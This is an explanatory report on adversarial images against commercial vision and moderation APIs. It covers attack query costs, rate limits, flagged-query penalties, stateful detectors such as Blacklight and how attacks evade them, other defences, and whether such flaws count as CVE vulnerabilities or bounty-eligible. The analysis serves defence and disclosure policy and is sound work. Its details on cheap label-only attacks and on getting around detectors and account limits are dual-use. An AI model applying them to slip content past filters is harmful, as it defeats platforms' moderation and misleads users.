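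These cost estimates use query counts from attacks on a research classifier with 1,000 labels, where the goal was a chosen wrong label. Fooling a commercial model such as Amazon's might take more queries or fewer, so the cost could differ. The figures are also medians, so about half the attacks needed more queries.

The shortest times may also be unachievable, because a rate limit is only an upper bound on speed. An attack that estimates gradients can send many test pictures together, since it needs all the answers before it takes its next step. An attack that tries one small change at a time must wait to see whether the score falls before it sends the next query. If each answer takes half a second, 11,550 queries sent one after another take 1.6 hours, whether the limit is 5 queries a second or 50.

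Costs also rise with the number of pictures. A thousand attacks of 11,550 queries each would cost about $8,100 at Amazon's prices, after the volume discount, and would take 64 hours at 50 queries a second. That expense matters to someone trying to get thousands of forbidden pictures past a filter, but not to someone disguising a single picture.

Researchers have to pay for queries just as attackers do, which helps explain why there is so little evidence on live services. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the few label-only attacks researchers had tried on commercial systems used only three to five images because the queries were expensive.

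A vendor would lose customers before its limits were low enough to make these attacks impractical. CoStar, the property-information company, has Amazon check more than 150,000 images a day, which is as many queries as 13 median attacks of the kind that needs the fewest queries in the table. A daily quota low enough to stop one such attack would stop CoStar before it had checked a tenth of its images. The vendor could set different quotas for different customers, but it would then be relying on what it knew about each customer instead of a general limit.

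### Attacks that need few queries

Rate limits can prevent a black-box attack only if the attacker has to query the service many times. In 2018, that was a fair assumption for attacks that learn from the service's answers. It was never true of transfer attacks, such as the recent ones on captions, which may need only a single query, well within the limits of even Azure's free tier.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily force an attacker to make many queries either. If a proportion s of prepared pictures works, and each has the same independent chance, an attacker who tries one after another needs

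1/s

attempts on average. For the weakest result on GPT-5.4 described earlier, 6% with one surrogate model, this comes to about 17 pictures. The calculation applies only if any of several pictures would do. Somebody who has to disguise one particular photograph can't replace it when the attack fails, and different versions of the same photograph may all fail for the same reason.

Attacks that learn from the API's answers have also become much cheaper, at least when the attacker only needs the label to change to any other label. The 2026 label-only attack needed about 20 queries on average against live services. That many queries would cost two cents at Amazon's price and take a minute at the rate limit of Azure's free tier.

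Query limits have more effect on attacks that still need many queries. In the tests by Suya and colleagues, a quota of 10,000 queries would have stopped the best targeted, label-only attack about four times in five. Attacks also need more queries against models trained to resist adversarial images.

A query limit is thus more effective when the model is harder to fool. A cap of 50 queries protects an ordinary model rather poorly, since the 2026 attack succeeded more than half the time within that number. The same cap could give much better protection to a model that takes thousands of queries to fool, though it would not stop an image that works on the first attempt.

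### Limits apply to accounts, not people

A rate limit restrains an attacker only if it applies to the attacker, but Google sets its limits by project and Amazon by account, rather than by person. These units are sensible for billing and managing traffic. All the applications and internet addresses that use a Google project share its limits, and Google states that one project's use doesn't affect another's allowance. On Amazon, raising an account's limit in one region or for one operation leaves its other limits unchanged.

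The strength of a limit depends partly on how hard it is for the same person to get access again. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can get around account restrictions, but argue that doing so still raises the cost of an attack. How much it adds depends on how the vendor checks identity and payment. A strict limit with weak checks may hold back an attacker less than a generous limit with strong ones.

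The mismatch can also harm honest customers. Many attackers never deal with Google or Amazon directly. They upload pictures to a website, which sends them to the vision service through its own account. All the site's users share that account's quota, so one person who uploads enough pictures could use it up and leave other people's pictures unchecked. Google lets its customers set lower limits for individual users, which partly solves this problem.

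Such a website pays Amazon a tenth of a cent to check each picture, and the uploader pays nothing. The website would therefore bear the $12 or $2,360 in the table, and the price would not deter the attacker. The website's own upload limits would matter more than anything the vendor publishes, and they can be generous. Debenedetti and colleagues mention that Facebook let users upload 1,000 images to an album at once.

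### Queries that cost more than others

Counting queries makes sense if they all carry the same risk for the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is rarely true of systems that filter out harmful material. A user risks almost nothing by uploading a holiday photograph to a social network, but if the filter catches a pornographic one, the network may slow down, suspend or close the account.

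They call a query flagged if the model assigns the picture to a forbidden category. The definition depends on the model's answer and not on what the picture really shows. A photograph of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography is a flagged query, while a pornographic picture that fools the filter is not. The cost of an attack is then

cost = Q × c + F × f,

where Q is the total number of queries, c is the basic cost of each one, F is the number of flagged queries, and f is the extra cost of being flagged. When f is much larger than c, an attack with few queries can still be expensive if the filter catches most of them.

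Existing attacks did badly by this measure. The researchers ran five label-only attacks on a standard ImageNet classifier, treating the picture's original label as the forbidden category. The table shows how many queries each attack typically needed to make the change to the picture acceptably small. The researchers measured that change by the overall distance between the original and altered pictures for some attacks, by the largest change to any colour value (8/255) for one, and by both for another.

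| Attack | Measure of the change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | overall distance | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary attack | overall distance | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | overall distance | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | overall distance | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

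At least half the queries were flagged in every case because of how these attacks work. They have no score to guide them, so they look for the boundary between the right label and a wrong one by sending pictures from both sides of it. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, a small random change to a picture on it is about equally likely to move the picture to either side. The attacker learns by comparing the answers from the two sides, and so needs the flagged queries.

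If every query costs a tenth of a cent and each flagged query costs the attacker another dollar in lost accounts and wasted time, RayS costs $244.33 per picture. Only 33 cents of that is for queries, and the rest is for flags. The one-dollar figure is invented, and Debenedetti and colleagues say that the true costs are hard to estimate and differ between applications. They therefore recommend that researchers report both total and flagged queries, so that readers can apply their own prices.

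They also modified the attacks to reduce the number of flagged queries, and the modified versions made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer than the originals. For RayS, this required a fairly modest increase in total queries. To reach a typical change of 8/255 on three sets of images, the modified version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as before, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total.

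Measured by overall distance, the modified version of HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. The researchers judged that modified attacks of this type would be worthwhile only if a flagged query cost about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. At a tenth of a cent per ordinary query, that is about a dollar per flagged query, and losing an established account could easily cost more.

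This trade makes ordinary rate limits somewhat more effective. If an attack that used to make 1,000 unflagged queries now has to make 350,000, it takes four days at one query a second instead of 17 minutes. A platform can therefore constrain the attacker in two ways, by punishing forbidden uploads and by limiting how much each user can upload. But the upload limit adds little against the modified RayS, which needs only two or three times as many queries as the original.

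Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 pictures. The detector rated each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. The original attack needed 172 flagged queries to reduce the typical change to 32/255, and the modified one needed 79. A change of that size is noticeable and is four times as large as the one in the tests on research models.

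They suggest that the commercial detector was harder to evade because it accepts only ordinary image files. The smallest change to a colour value in such a file is one step out of 255. Many attacks use much finer changes to test which of two directions is better, and rounding erases the difference. Researchers who test only on their own models, where a colour value can be any fraction, may therefore underestimate how many queries an attack on a live service would take.

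Even 79 flagged queries are a lot if somebody is paying attention. A social network that suspended users after ten forbidden uploads would stop this attack about an eighth of the way through. If the network instead acted on each flag with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an account survived F flags would be

(1 − p)^F.

With a 1% chance of suspension per flag, an account would have a 45% chance of surviving 79 flags and an 18% chance of surviving 172, so halving the number of flags would help the attacker. With a 10% chance per flag, the account would survive 79 flags only about once in 4,000 attempts, so the improvement would hardly matter. Debenedetti and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 flagged queries per picture in their tests because they thought larger budgets unrealistic against any system that monitors its users.

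The argument about unequal costs applies to platforms that punish forbidden uploads, and much less to companies that sell moderation as a service. Their customers pay to have possibly forbidden pictures checked, so a flag is a normal result. Every query to the commercial detector in the experiment cost the same, whatever the result. Ordinary labelling has no forbidden category, so a customer who receives the label "dog" 5,000 times has broken no rule. A vendor that wants to recognise an attack there has to check how similar the pictures are to one another, because the labels alone are not suspicious.

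## What vendors can do on their side

Attackers who use a service's answers to refine a picture send many slightly different versions of it, which ordinary customers seldom do. A vendor can therefore record queries and look for near-duplicates. Researchers call this stateful detection because it depends on past queries as well as the current one. It can't catch a transfer attack that sends only one picture. A vendor can also make each answer less informative, alter pictures before analysing them, or train a model that is harder to fool.

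### Recognising an attack by its repetition

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first detector that finds attacks by comparing an account's queries with each other. They trained a separate neural network to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a slightly shifted, rotated or brightened copy. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar pictures the same account has sent and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the vendor treats the query as part of an attack and closes the account.

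Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a research collection of very small photographs in ten classes, using two targeted attacks that use only the top label. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time. The faster one made 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms, while the slower one made 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows, because it clears an account's record after each alarm and then needs 50 earlier pictures for its next comparison. An attacker would thus lose hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one picture. They also designed attacks against their own detector, and the most effective still triggered 97 alarms on average.

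Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker needs another resource, such as a valid credit card or phone number, to open each new account. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues objected that attackers often control many accounts. In their example, an attack of 328 queries set off the 2019 detector six times, but the model answered the other 322 queries and the attack succeeded.

Their own detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those of all users, regardless of account. It first rounds the colour values coarsely, which erases most faint changes. It then cuts the picture into short overlapping strips and applies a one-way hash, which turns each strip into a number from which the strip can't feasibly be recovered. The calculation includes a secret random value, so outsiders can't predict the result. Blacklight keeps 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint and flags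 a new query if more than half of its numbers match those of an earlier query.

Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight attacks on four research models, with up to 100,000 queries per picture. Blacklight detected every attack, seven of them within an average of two to eight queries. The boundary attack took 18 to 42 queries to detect because it approaches the original picture slowly. On the ImageNet model, six of the attacks succeeded on at least 93% of pictures without Blacklight. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, none of the eight succeeded. It flagged at least 95% of each attack's queries on that model, so the attacker received very few answers to learn from.

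A vendor can't keep fingerprints forever, so an attack might outlast them. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) calculated that if the vendor deleted its fingerprints daily, the fastest attack in their tests would still take about three years.

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that current detectors remain vulnerable to attacks tailored to them. Detectors also have less time to react than they used to, since the label-only attack that Liu and colleagues ran on live services in 2026 needed only about 20 queries. Blacklight usually detects an attack within two to eight queries, which would be quick enough, but its inventors tested it on older attacks.

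### Honest customers who look like attackers

A detector that looks for similar pictures will also flag legitimate ones, such as security camera frames or a burst of photographs of the same dog. Li, Shan and colleagues measured how often Blacklight flagged legitimate pictures. For two of their tests, they also tried an ordinary perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to recognise a picture even after substantial editing. Companies use such hashes to find copyrighted pictures or images of child abuse.

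| Honest pictures | Flagged by Blacklight | Flagged by an ordinary perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million pictures from ImageNet | 0.37% | not reported |
| Flickr photographs found with the same search word | 0.37% on average | over 10% |
| Video frames of celebrities | 1.74% | 67% |

The Flickr rate varied from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The researchers had removed exact duplicates from the Flickr photographs and video frames, so customers who send the same file twice could trigger more alarms. A vendor could exempt exact copies, because an attacker learns nothing new from them if the service always returns the same answer for the same picture.

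Even a false-positive rate of 0.37% produces many false alarms on a large service. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from an attacker, or 100 in a million. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.37% of the rest raises about 3,700 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms are wrong. Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day, according to Li, Shan and colleagues. At the same rate, Blacklight would wrongly flag about 1.1 million of them.

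How a vendor responds to an alarm matters as much as the false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would raise an alarm, though they acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. At that rate, CoStar's 150,000 pictures a day would set off about 150 false alarms. A vendor that closed accounts at the first alarm would probably lose CoStar as a customer on the first morning. Li, Shan and colleagues prefer to reject only the suspicious query, so that a false alarm leaves the customer without just one answer. If the customer uses the API for moderation, however, somebody then has to check the picture or decide whether to publish it unchecked.

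*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms as fundamental to stateful detectors. A looser definition of "similar" queries catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers.

Vendors can ease this trade-off by checking more than the similarity between queries. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) describe a detector that collects similar queries, then applies a statistical test for drift in their scores. In an attack, each picture depends on earlier answers, so the score for the original label tends to drift. Camera frames also resemble one another, but their scores should rise and fall without any pattern.

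They hid the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks among 7,000 ordinary pictures, including 2,000 camera stills, and repeated this for five types of attack. On ImageNet, an average of 42% of the queries Blacklight flagged were false alarms, compared with 6% for the new detector. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills. But the new detector took an average of 45 queries to detect an attack on ImageNet pictures, more than twice as many as the label-only attack of 2026 needed to fool a live service.

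Other researchers are also moving away from comparing single pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes judging whole sequences of queries, partly because honest users' pictures can be unexpectedly similar. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a model trained to recognise how an attacker's queries change from one to the next. A vendor can combine this model with a stateful detector.

### Storage and privacy

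Storing the records is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a user querying at Google's maximum rate for 100 hours would send 10.8 million pictures. The lists of numbers representing those pictures would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month to store. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes per million queries, or 600 gigabytes for a day of Facebook's images. A longer history makes detection more reliable but takes more space, as *AdvQDet* (2024) points out.

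Privacy risks are harder to quantify. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' pictures for longer than necessary creates a risk, and their detector avoids this by storing only the lists of numbers. Blacklight's one-way hashes reveal even less about what a picture shows, but a vendor that holds the fingerprints and the secret value can still check whether anyone has sent a particular picture. Comparing queries across accounts also leaks a little information between customers, which a hospital or a law firm might object to. If the service rejects a customer's first copy of a picture, the customer can guess that somebody else has recently sent a very similar one.

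### Giving away less in each answer

A vendor can return fewer labels, round the scores or leave them out. This hinders attacks that follow small changes in a score. If a score falls from 92.3 to 92.1 and the service shows only whole numbers, the attacker sees 92 both times and cannot tell that the score fell. These measures have no effect on images prepared entirely on other models.

Hiding scores is a weaker defence than it used to be. In the Blacklight tests on ImageNet, with no detector in place, the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99% of pictures when scores were available, using 11,201 queries on average. Its label-only version succeeded on 20% and averaged 63,492 queries. But four newer label-only attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of pictures, with averages between 8,783 and 12,402 queries. The comparison is approximate because the attacks did not all measure changes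 to the picture in the same way. Scores still help attackers, as tests by Suya and colleagues showed.

Hiding confidence scores or returning fewer labels also makes a vision API less useful to honest customers. Amazon's moderation scores let a children's website set a stricter threshold than a newspaper, and without them Amazon would have to choose one threshold for both. Someone who uses labels to search a photo library would lose results if the service returned only the top few.

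Vendors can also alter the scores without changing the label. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) proposes adjusting the scores after the model has produced them, so that an attack that follows them goes in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries per picture, a model with this protection labelled 80.59% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence. The method did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and it made the scores better estimates of how often the model was right. It would not mislead an attacker who uses only the label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) deals with score-based attackers who adapt to the defence.

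### Altering pictures before analysis

A service can also compress each picture, resize it or add noise to it before passing it to the model, to try to destroy the attacker's changes. Fixed alterations have a poor record. Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that neither JPEG compression nor reducing the number of colour levels stopped their query-based attack.

Random alterations work differently, because they make the answers less reliable as measurements. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh random noise to every query. Suppose an attacker's small change really lowers a score by 0.2 points, but the noise typically moves each answer by a whole point. A single comparison then says almost nothing about the change. If the attacker repeats a measurement k times and averages the answers, the typical error falls from s to

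s/√k,

so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. Noise can therefore make a limit on queries more effective. Qin and colleagues show that the protection depends on how large the service's noise is compared with the changes that the attacker is testing.

Noise strong enough to hinder an attacker can also spoil fine detail in legitimate users' pictures. Even weak noise may change a photograph's score between submissions, so a picture close to a moderation threshold might pass once and fail the next time. Random alterations are also less promising against transfer attacks, since attackers often prepare their pictures to survive shifting and resizing.

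Stateful detectors may be more useful in combination with other defences. When Ali and colleagues added random cropping and resizing to these detectors, the success rates of their own attacks fell by up to 26.5%.

### Training a model that is harder to fool

The defences above mostly interfere with the attacker's search. Adversarial training instead changes the model by adding adversarial images, with their correct labels, to its training data. It is the only one of these measures aimed directly at both transfer attacks and query-based attacks.

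Chen and colleagues' detector can't recognise a transfer attack, so they recommended combining it with a model trained on adversarial pictures made on several other models. They trained such a model on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with pictures made on a model that had played no part in the training. A one-step transfer attack succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% on an ordinary model. For targeted pictures made with a stronger method, the success rate fell from 18.8% to 1.0%. But the training also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

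This is a large loss of accuracy for a service that receives few attacks. Per 100 pictures, the training prevents about 59 mistakes if all the pictures come from attackers, but adds about 7 if none do. If every mistake is equally harmful, the training reduces total harm only when more than about one picture in ten is adversarial. If one in 10,000 is, a mistake caused by an attacker would have to be more than 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the training. That might be true for an assistant that gives medical advice, but is unlikely for software that sorts holiday photographs. These figures come from a small research model in 2019, and a modern commercial model may lose a different amount of accuracy.

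Zhang and colleagues, whose altered pictures misled models about medicines and historical events, doubt that better models will solve the problem soon. They say that adaptive attackers have quickly broken most proposed defences, and that the rest cover only a narrow range of attacks. They also argue that partial robustness may not be enough. If a model resists 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who prepares 20 versions of a picture has a 64% chance that at least one works.

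### Designing a service around a fallible model

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about making the whole system safer, even if its model can still be fooled. They suggest that models should state what they see so that users can spot mistakes. This conflicts with the idea of revealing less information, since a one-word answer leaves the user little to check. The suggestion also fails when nobody can compare the description with the picture, as with many blind users and most automated moderation.

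Zhang and colleagues also raise cryptographic proof of a picture's origin as a hypothetical solution. A camera would attach a record tying the image to the device that took it. A vendor could then detect later changes to a news photograph, for example, without having to know which attack produced them. Many legitimate pictures, such as scans of old photographs, would have no such record, so a service couldn't simply reject everything without one.

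If attacks become common, platforms might limit how widely a model's answers spread, label them as possibly manipulated, or help corrections reach people who saw a false answer. These measures work whether the attacker used queries or surrogate models, because they reduce the harm after the model has made a mistake. They also make correct answers less visible or less trusted, which harms everyone who relies on them.

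### What is visible from outside

Customers can see some of these measures. Google's and Amazon's labelling services return scores, so neither withholds as much information as it could. Google rates explicit content in words instead of scores, which reveals less, though it may not do this as a defence.

Stored fingerprints, random noise and adversarial training are much harder to recognise from a service's answers. A vendor that used them would also have some reason to keep the details secret, because some defences depend on secrecy. The detector of Chen and colleagues relies on a secret network for comparing pictures, and Blacklight relies on a secret random value. Both groups, like Lee and colleagues, tested their detectors on research models, so their results don't show whether any commercial service uses one.

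## Whether an adversarial image counts as a security vulnerability

Software companies have an established routine for security vulnerabilities. The finder reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and many companies reward such reports through bug bounty programmes. A researcher who finds that a vision service misreads altered images can rely on this routine only if the vendor accepts the finding as a vulnerability rather than an ordinary model error. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them. Only 48 of the 264 mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies.

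### The argument for calling it a vulnerability

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors deal with software flaws, defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviour that allow somebody to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A flaw can therefore qualify even if it breaks an unwritten rule. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* to examine how the security profession should handle flaws in machine learning.

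An adversarial image can meet this definition. A company buys a moderation or identity-checking service to stop people who try to get past it, so it expects the service to withstand those attempts. Someone who gets an altered picture past the service has exploited a weakness to break a security expectation.

The argument works only where such an expectation exists. If somebody alters a picture of a dog so that a photo album app labels it "cat", the album's owner will miss that picture when searching for dogs. The owner wanted accurate labels but wasn't relying on them to keep anyone out, so this is a product fault rather than a security breach.

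A moderation filter is clearly expected to enforce the platform's rule against certain pictures, so an uploader who alters a picture to get it through has broken the rule by exploiting the filter.

A false caption read to a blind user is harder to classify. An inaccurate description seems like a quality problem, but if an attacker chooses the error, the user hears the attacker's message as though it came from a trusted service. Someone who runs a web page can already write false alt text by hand, without any model failing. The altered picture gives the attacker something new only when the user relies on a separate service, such as an app that captions pictures itself, to describe what other people have posted. The attack then breaks the user's expectation that the description is independent of whoever posted the picture.

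Spring and colleagues argue that what counts as a vulnerability depends on the setting. They use an example from Allen Householder, one of the group, that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, image classifiers had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until companies put the classifiers in self-driving cars. A captioning model could therefore acquire a vulnerability when an app starts reading its captions to blind people, even if the model hasn't changed. This is awkward for companies such as Google and Amazon, which sell the same labelling service to photo-album apps and content moderators and can't always know which customers rely on it for security.

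### The argument against

Those who don't consider an adversarial image a security vulnerability can argue that the weakness affects a whole class of models rather than one product, that no patch removes it, and that a single misread picture is the kind of error every model makes.

A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if thousands of products share it. Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in a program's configuration, in the program itself, in a protocol that many programs follow, and in an underlying algorithm. Their precedent for the last kind is MD5, an algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files. After researchers learned to make different files with the same fingerprint, the weakness received a single entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue that assigns standard numbers to software flaws. The comparison with MD5 is imperfect because its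 users could switch to a stronger algorithm, whereas nobody can offer a platform an equally accurate image classifier that is immune to adversarial images.

A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if no patch exists. Security teams distinguish a fix, which removes the flaw or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or limits the damage. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign CVE numbers should do so whether or not a fix exists.

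Assigning a CVE number to a flaw that has no fix can cause problems. Spring and colleagues explain that when US regulations require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, agencies usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE numbers. If a single entry covered every neural network, those agencies could comply only by switching their models off. This is a good reason to be careful about issuing CVE numbers, but it doesn't show that the weakness is harmless.

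Whether a misread picture is merely an error depends on who controls it. The objection holds for the photo album, where an altered picture of a dog causes no more harm than an ordinary mistake, but it is much weaker for moderation. Suppose a filter misses 5% of forbidden pictures. An attack that works 90% of the time raises someone's chance of posting a particular forbidden picture from 5% to 90%. The filter's accuracy on everyone else's pictures hasn't changed, but the attacker can now largely decide which picture it misses. Likewise, an attacker can choose a false caption for the blind user that serves a purpose, rather than leaving the mistake to chance.

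This distinction affects what a researcher has to prove. One altered picture shows that a mistake is possible, but not that an attacker can produce such mistakes at will. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) lists the need for statistical evidence among the main differences between reporting flaws in machine learning and in traditional software. A convincing report would need results from many altered pictures and a comparison with unaltered ones.

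### What CERT/CC, the CVE Program and NIST have decided

CERT/CC has come closest to a plain yes. In March 2020 it published a note on models trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Three of the four people who wrote it also wrote the paper by Spring and colleagues. CERT/CC calls the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and says that an attacker who can influence what such a model classifies can force it to make arbitrary mistakes. In symbols, if a trained network f gives the label y to an input x, the attacker can find an input x′ such that

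‖x − x′‖ < ε and f(x′) = y′,

where ε is a small distance and y′ is a different label of the attacker's choice.

The note's definition is incomplete because it doesn't specify how small ε should be. A network's scores change continuously, so a picture that isn't exactly on the boundary between two labels will keep its label if the change is small enough. Whether a given model is vulnerable therefore depends on the perturbation budget. In the tests on commercial captioning models, success rates fell steeply as the budget shrank.

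CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution to adversarial attacks. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but does not guarantee they will fail, and other protections around the model. It rejected defences that preprocess the input, because they fail against an attacker who knows about them. The attacks it knew of took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

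The note had few practical consequences for vendors. CERT/CC notified none of them because the note describes no particular product. It also left blank the fields used to calculate a severity score, so the 0 shown on the page does not mean that CERT/CC considered the flaw harmless. CERT/CC last updated the note in June 2020.

The CVE Program has not ruled on adversarial images, but its current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, contain most of what it would need to do so. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also include CERT/CC's wording about violating a security policy. Organisations that assign CVE numbers must not refuse one solely because a product uses AI. The program presented this principle at a workshop in October 2024 and summarised it in its notes as "Open season on cloud! And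 AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024).

Under other CVE rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes the mislabelled dog. Bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" normally should not count either. That description seems to fit a moderation filter, since vendors warn that their filters miss things. The rule has an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective. A researcher could argue that a filter is ineffective if anyone with the right method can get past it, but the vendor could reply that it still stops nearly everyone else. The rules therefore make it hard to count a filter bypass as a vulnerability, even though moderation filters carry the clearest expectation of security.

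The assigning organisation has some discretion. If it can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should lean towards issuing a number. If a vendor declares that its own product has a vulnerability, other organisations should accept that. A moderation company could therefore settle the matter for its own filter by declaring that adversarial images count as vulnerabilities.

The rules also affect whether one number should cover all neural networks. Products that rely on the same technique share a number if nobody can use the technique securely. Otherwise, each vulnerable product gets its own. A classifier that labels only its owner's photographs faces no attacker, so it arguably uses the technique securely. On that reading, a number would belong to a particular moderation filter, not to the algorithm CERT/CC described.

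NVIDIA argues against assigning CVE identifiers to AI models in most cases. In its view, adversarial prompts and similar failures look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition, and the real vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and runs the models. This is sensible for a bug in a program that opens model files, but less helpful for adversarial images, because the model can misread a picture even when the surrounding software works perfectly. NVIDIA also describes the definition only in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and leaves out the broader wording about security policies.

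According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from before a spring 2025 conference, a working group was drafting a position on AI-related flaws. The program recorded that members at a later meeting asked for precise guidance on separating vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The 2026 rules on what counts as a vulnerability contain no separate test for AI models.

In the vocabulary of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a weakness is a type of flaw, and a vulnerability is a case of it in a particular product. The catalogue's entry CWE-1039 already covers automatic recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle adversarial changes to their input. Cisco reports that version 4.15 updated the entry as an AI-related weakness. The remaining dispute is therefore about when a product with this weakness has a vulnerability.

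NIST's 2025 taxonomy classes adversarial examples as attacks on a model's integrity, one of the three properties in the CVE definition. This supports treating them as a security problem, but it doesn't resolve that dispute, because a vendor can't use a classification of attacks to decide which reports deserve a fix or a reward. Spring and colleagues criticised an earlier NIST draft for failing to connect the terms of adversarial machine learning with those standard in information security.

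### What bug bounties accept

Each company decides what its bounty covers, so a researcher may get a clearer answer from the bounty's policy. Piao and colleagues counted how often company policies up to August 2025 listed AI-related flaws as accepted or excluded.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
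| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies seem more willing to accept a deliberately altered input as a vulnerability than an answer that is simply wrong. But five mentions of adversarial examples among 264 companies is very little evidence, and the counts omit the conditions companies attach.

Google's conditions are unusually specific. It accepts reports of adversarial images if an attacker can "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and gain from it. It excludes wrong outputs with no compelling attack scenario and no feasible way to harm Google or its users. Google (2023) first published these conditions in October 2023, and they still appeared in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in March 2025.

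Google puts these reports in a programme for "abuse risks", which it distinguishes from ordinary security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability has a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature, so Google keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale misuse. This largely answers the objection that no patch exists, since a report can earn a reward without one. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on the likely harm and how easily an attacker could cause it.

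Google doesn't reward reports of issues it already knows about. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks can misclassify altered images, so to earn a reward, a report would presumably have to describe a specific way to bypass a particular control. In October 2025, Google launched a separate bounty for AI products that excludes jailbreaks and content-related issues, SecurityWeek's Ionut Arghire reported, so the older criteria may no longer apply to all of its products.

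Microsoft has published two descriptions of what counts as a vulnerability, and they lead to different results. One, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), covers an adversarial image if a clear change to a valid input consistently produces a wrong output and has a demonstrable security impact. Microsoft excludes attacks whose results only the attacker sees. It treats attacks as more serious when other users see the manipulated answer or when the answer affects decisions about them. A false caption read to a blind user could plausibly qualify under this description.

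The accompanying severity table is stricter. As of November 2024, Microsoft rated an adversarial image "Critical" or "Important" only if it let the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. Which of the two ratings applies depends on whether the victim has to do something first, such as click a link. If the attacker only influences the output, Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. Microsoft says the table, not the 2023 explanation, contains the authoritative definitions.

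The next table shows how these rules would probably apply to the three cases, assuming that the attack works reliably.

| Rules | Dog mislabelled in a photo album | Moderation filter evaded | False caption read to a blind user |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program, 2026 | No, because there is no security impact | Doubtful, because detection is imperfect anyway | Possible, if the caption breaks a security expectation |
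| Google, March 2025 | No | Yes, if the filter is a security control | Unclear, because it harms a user but a caption is not a security control |
| Microsoft's explanation, 2023 | No | Yes, if the security impact is demonstrable | Possible, because another user receives the answer |
| Microsoft's severity table, 2024 | Content-related issue | Content-related issue, unless it exposes another user's data or privileges | Content-related issue |

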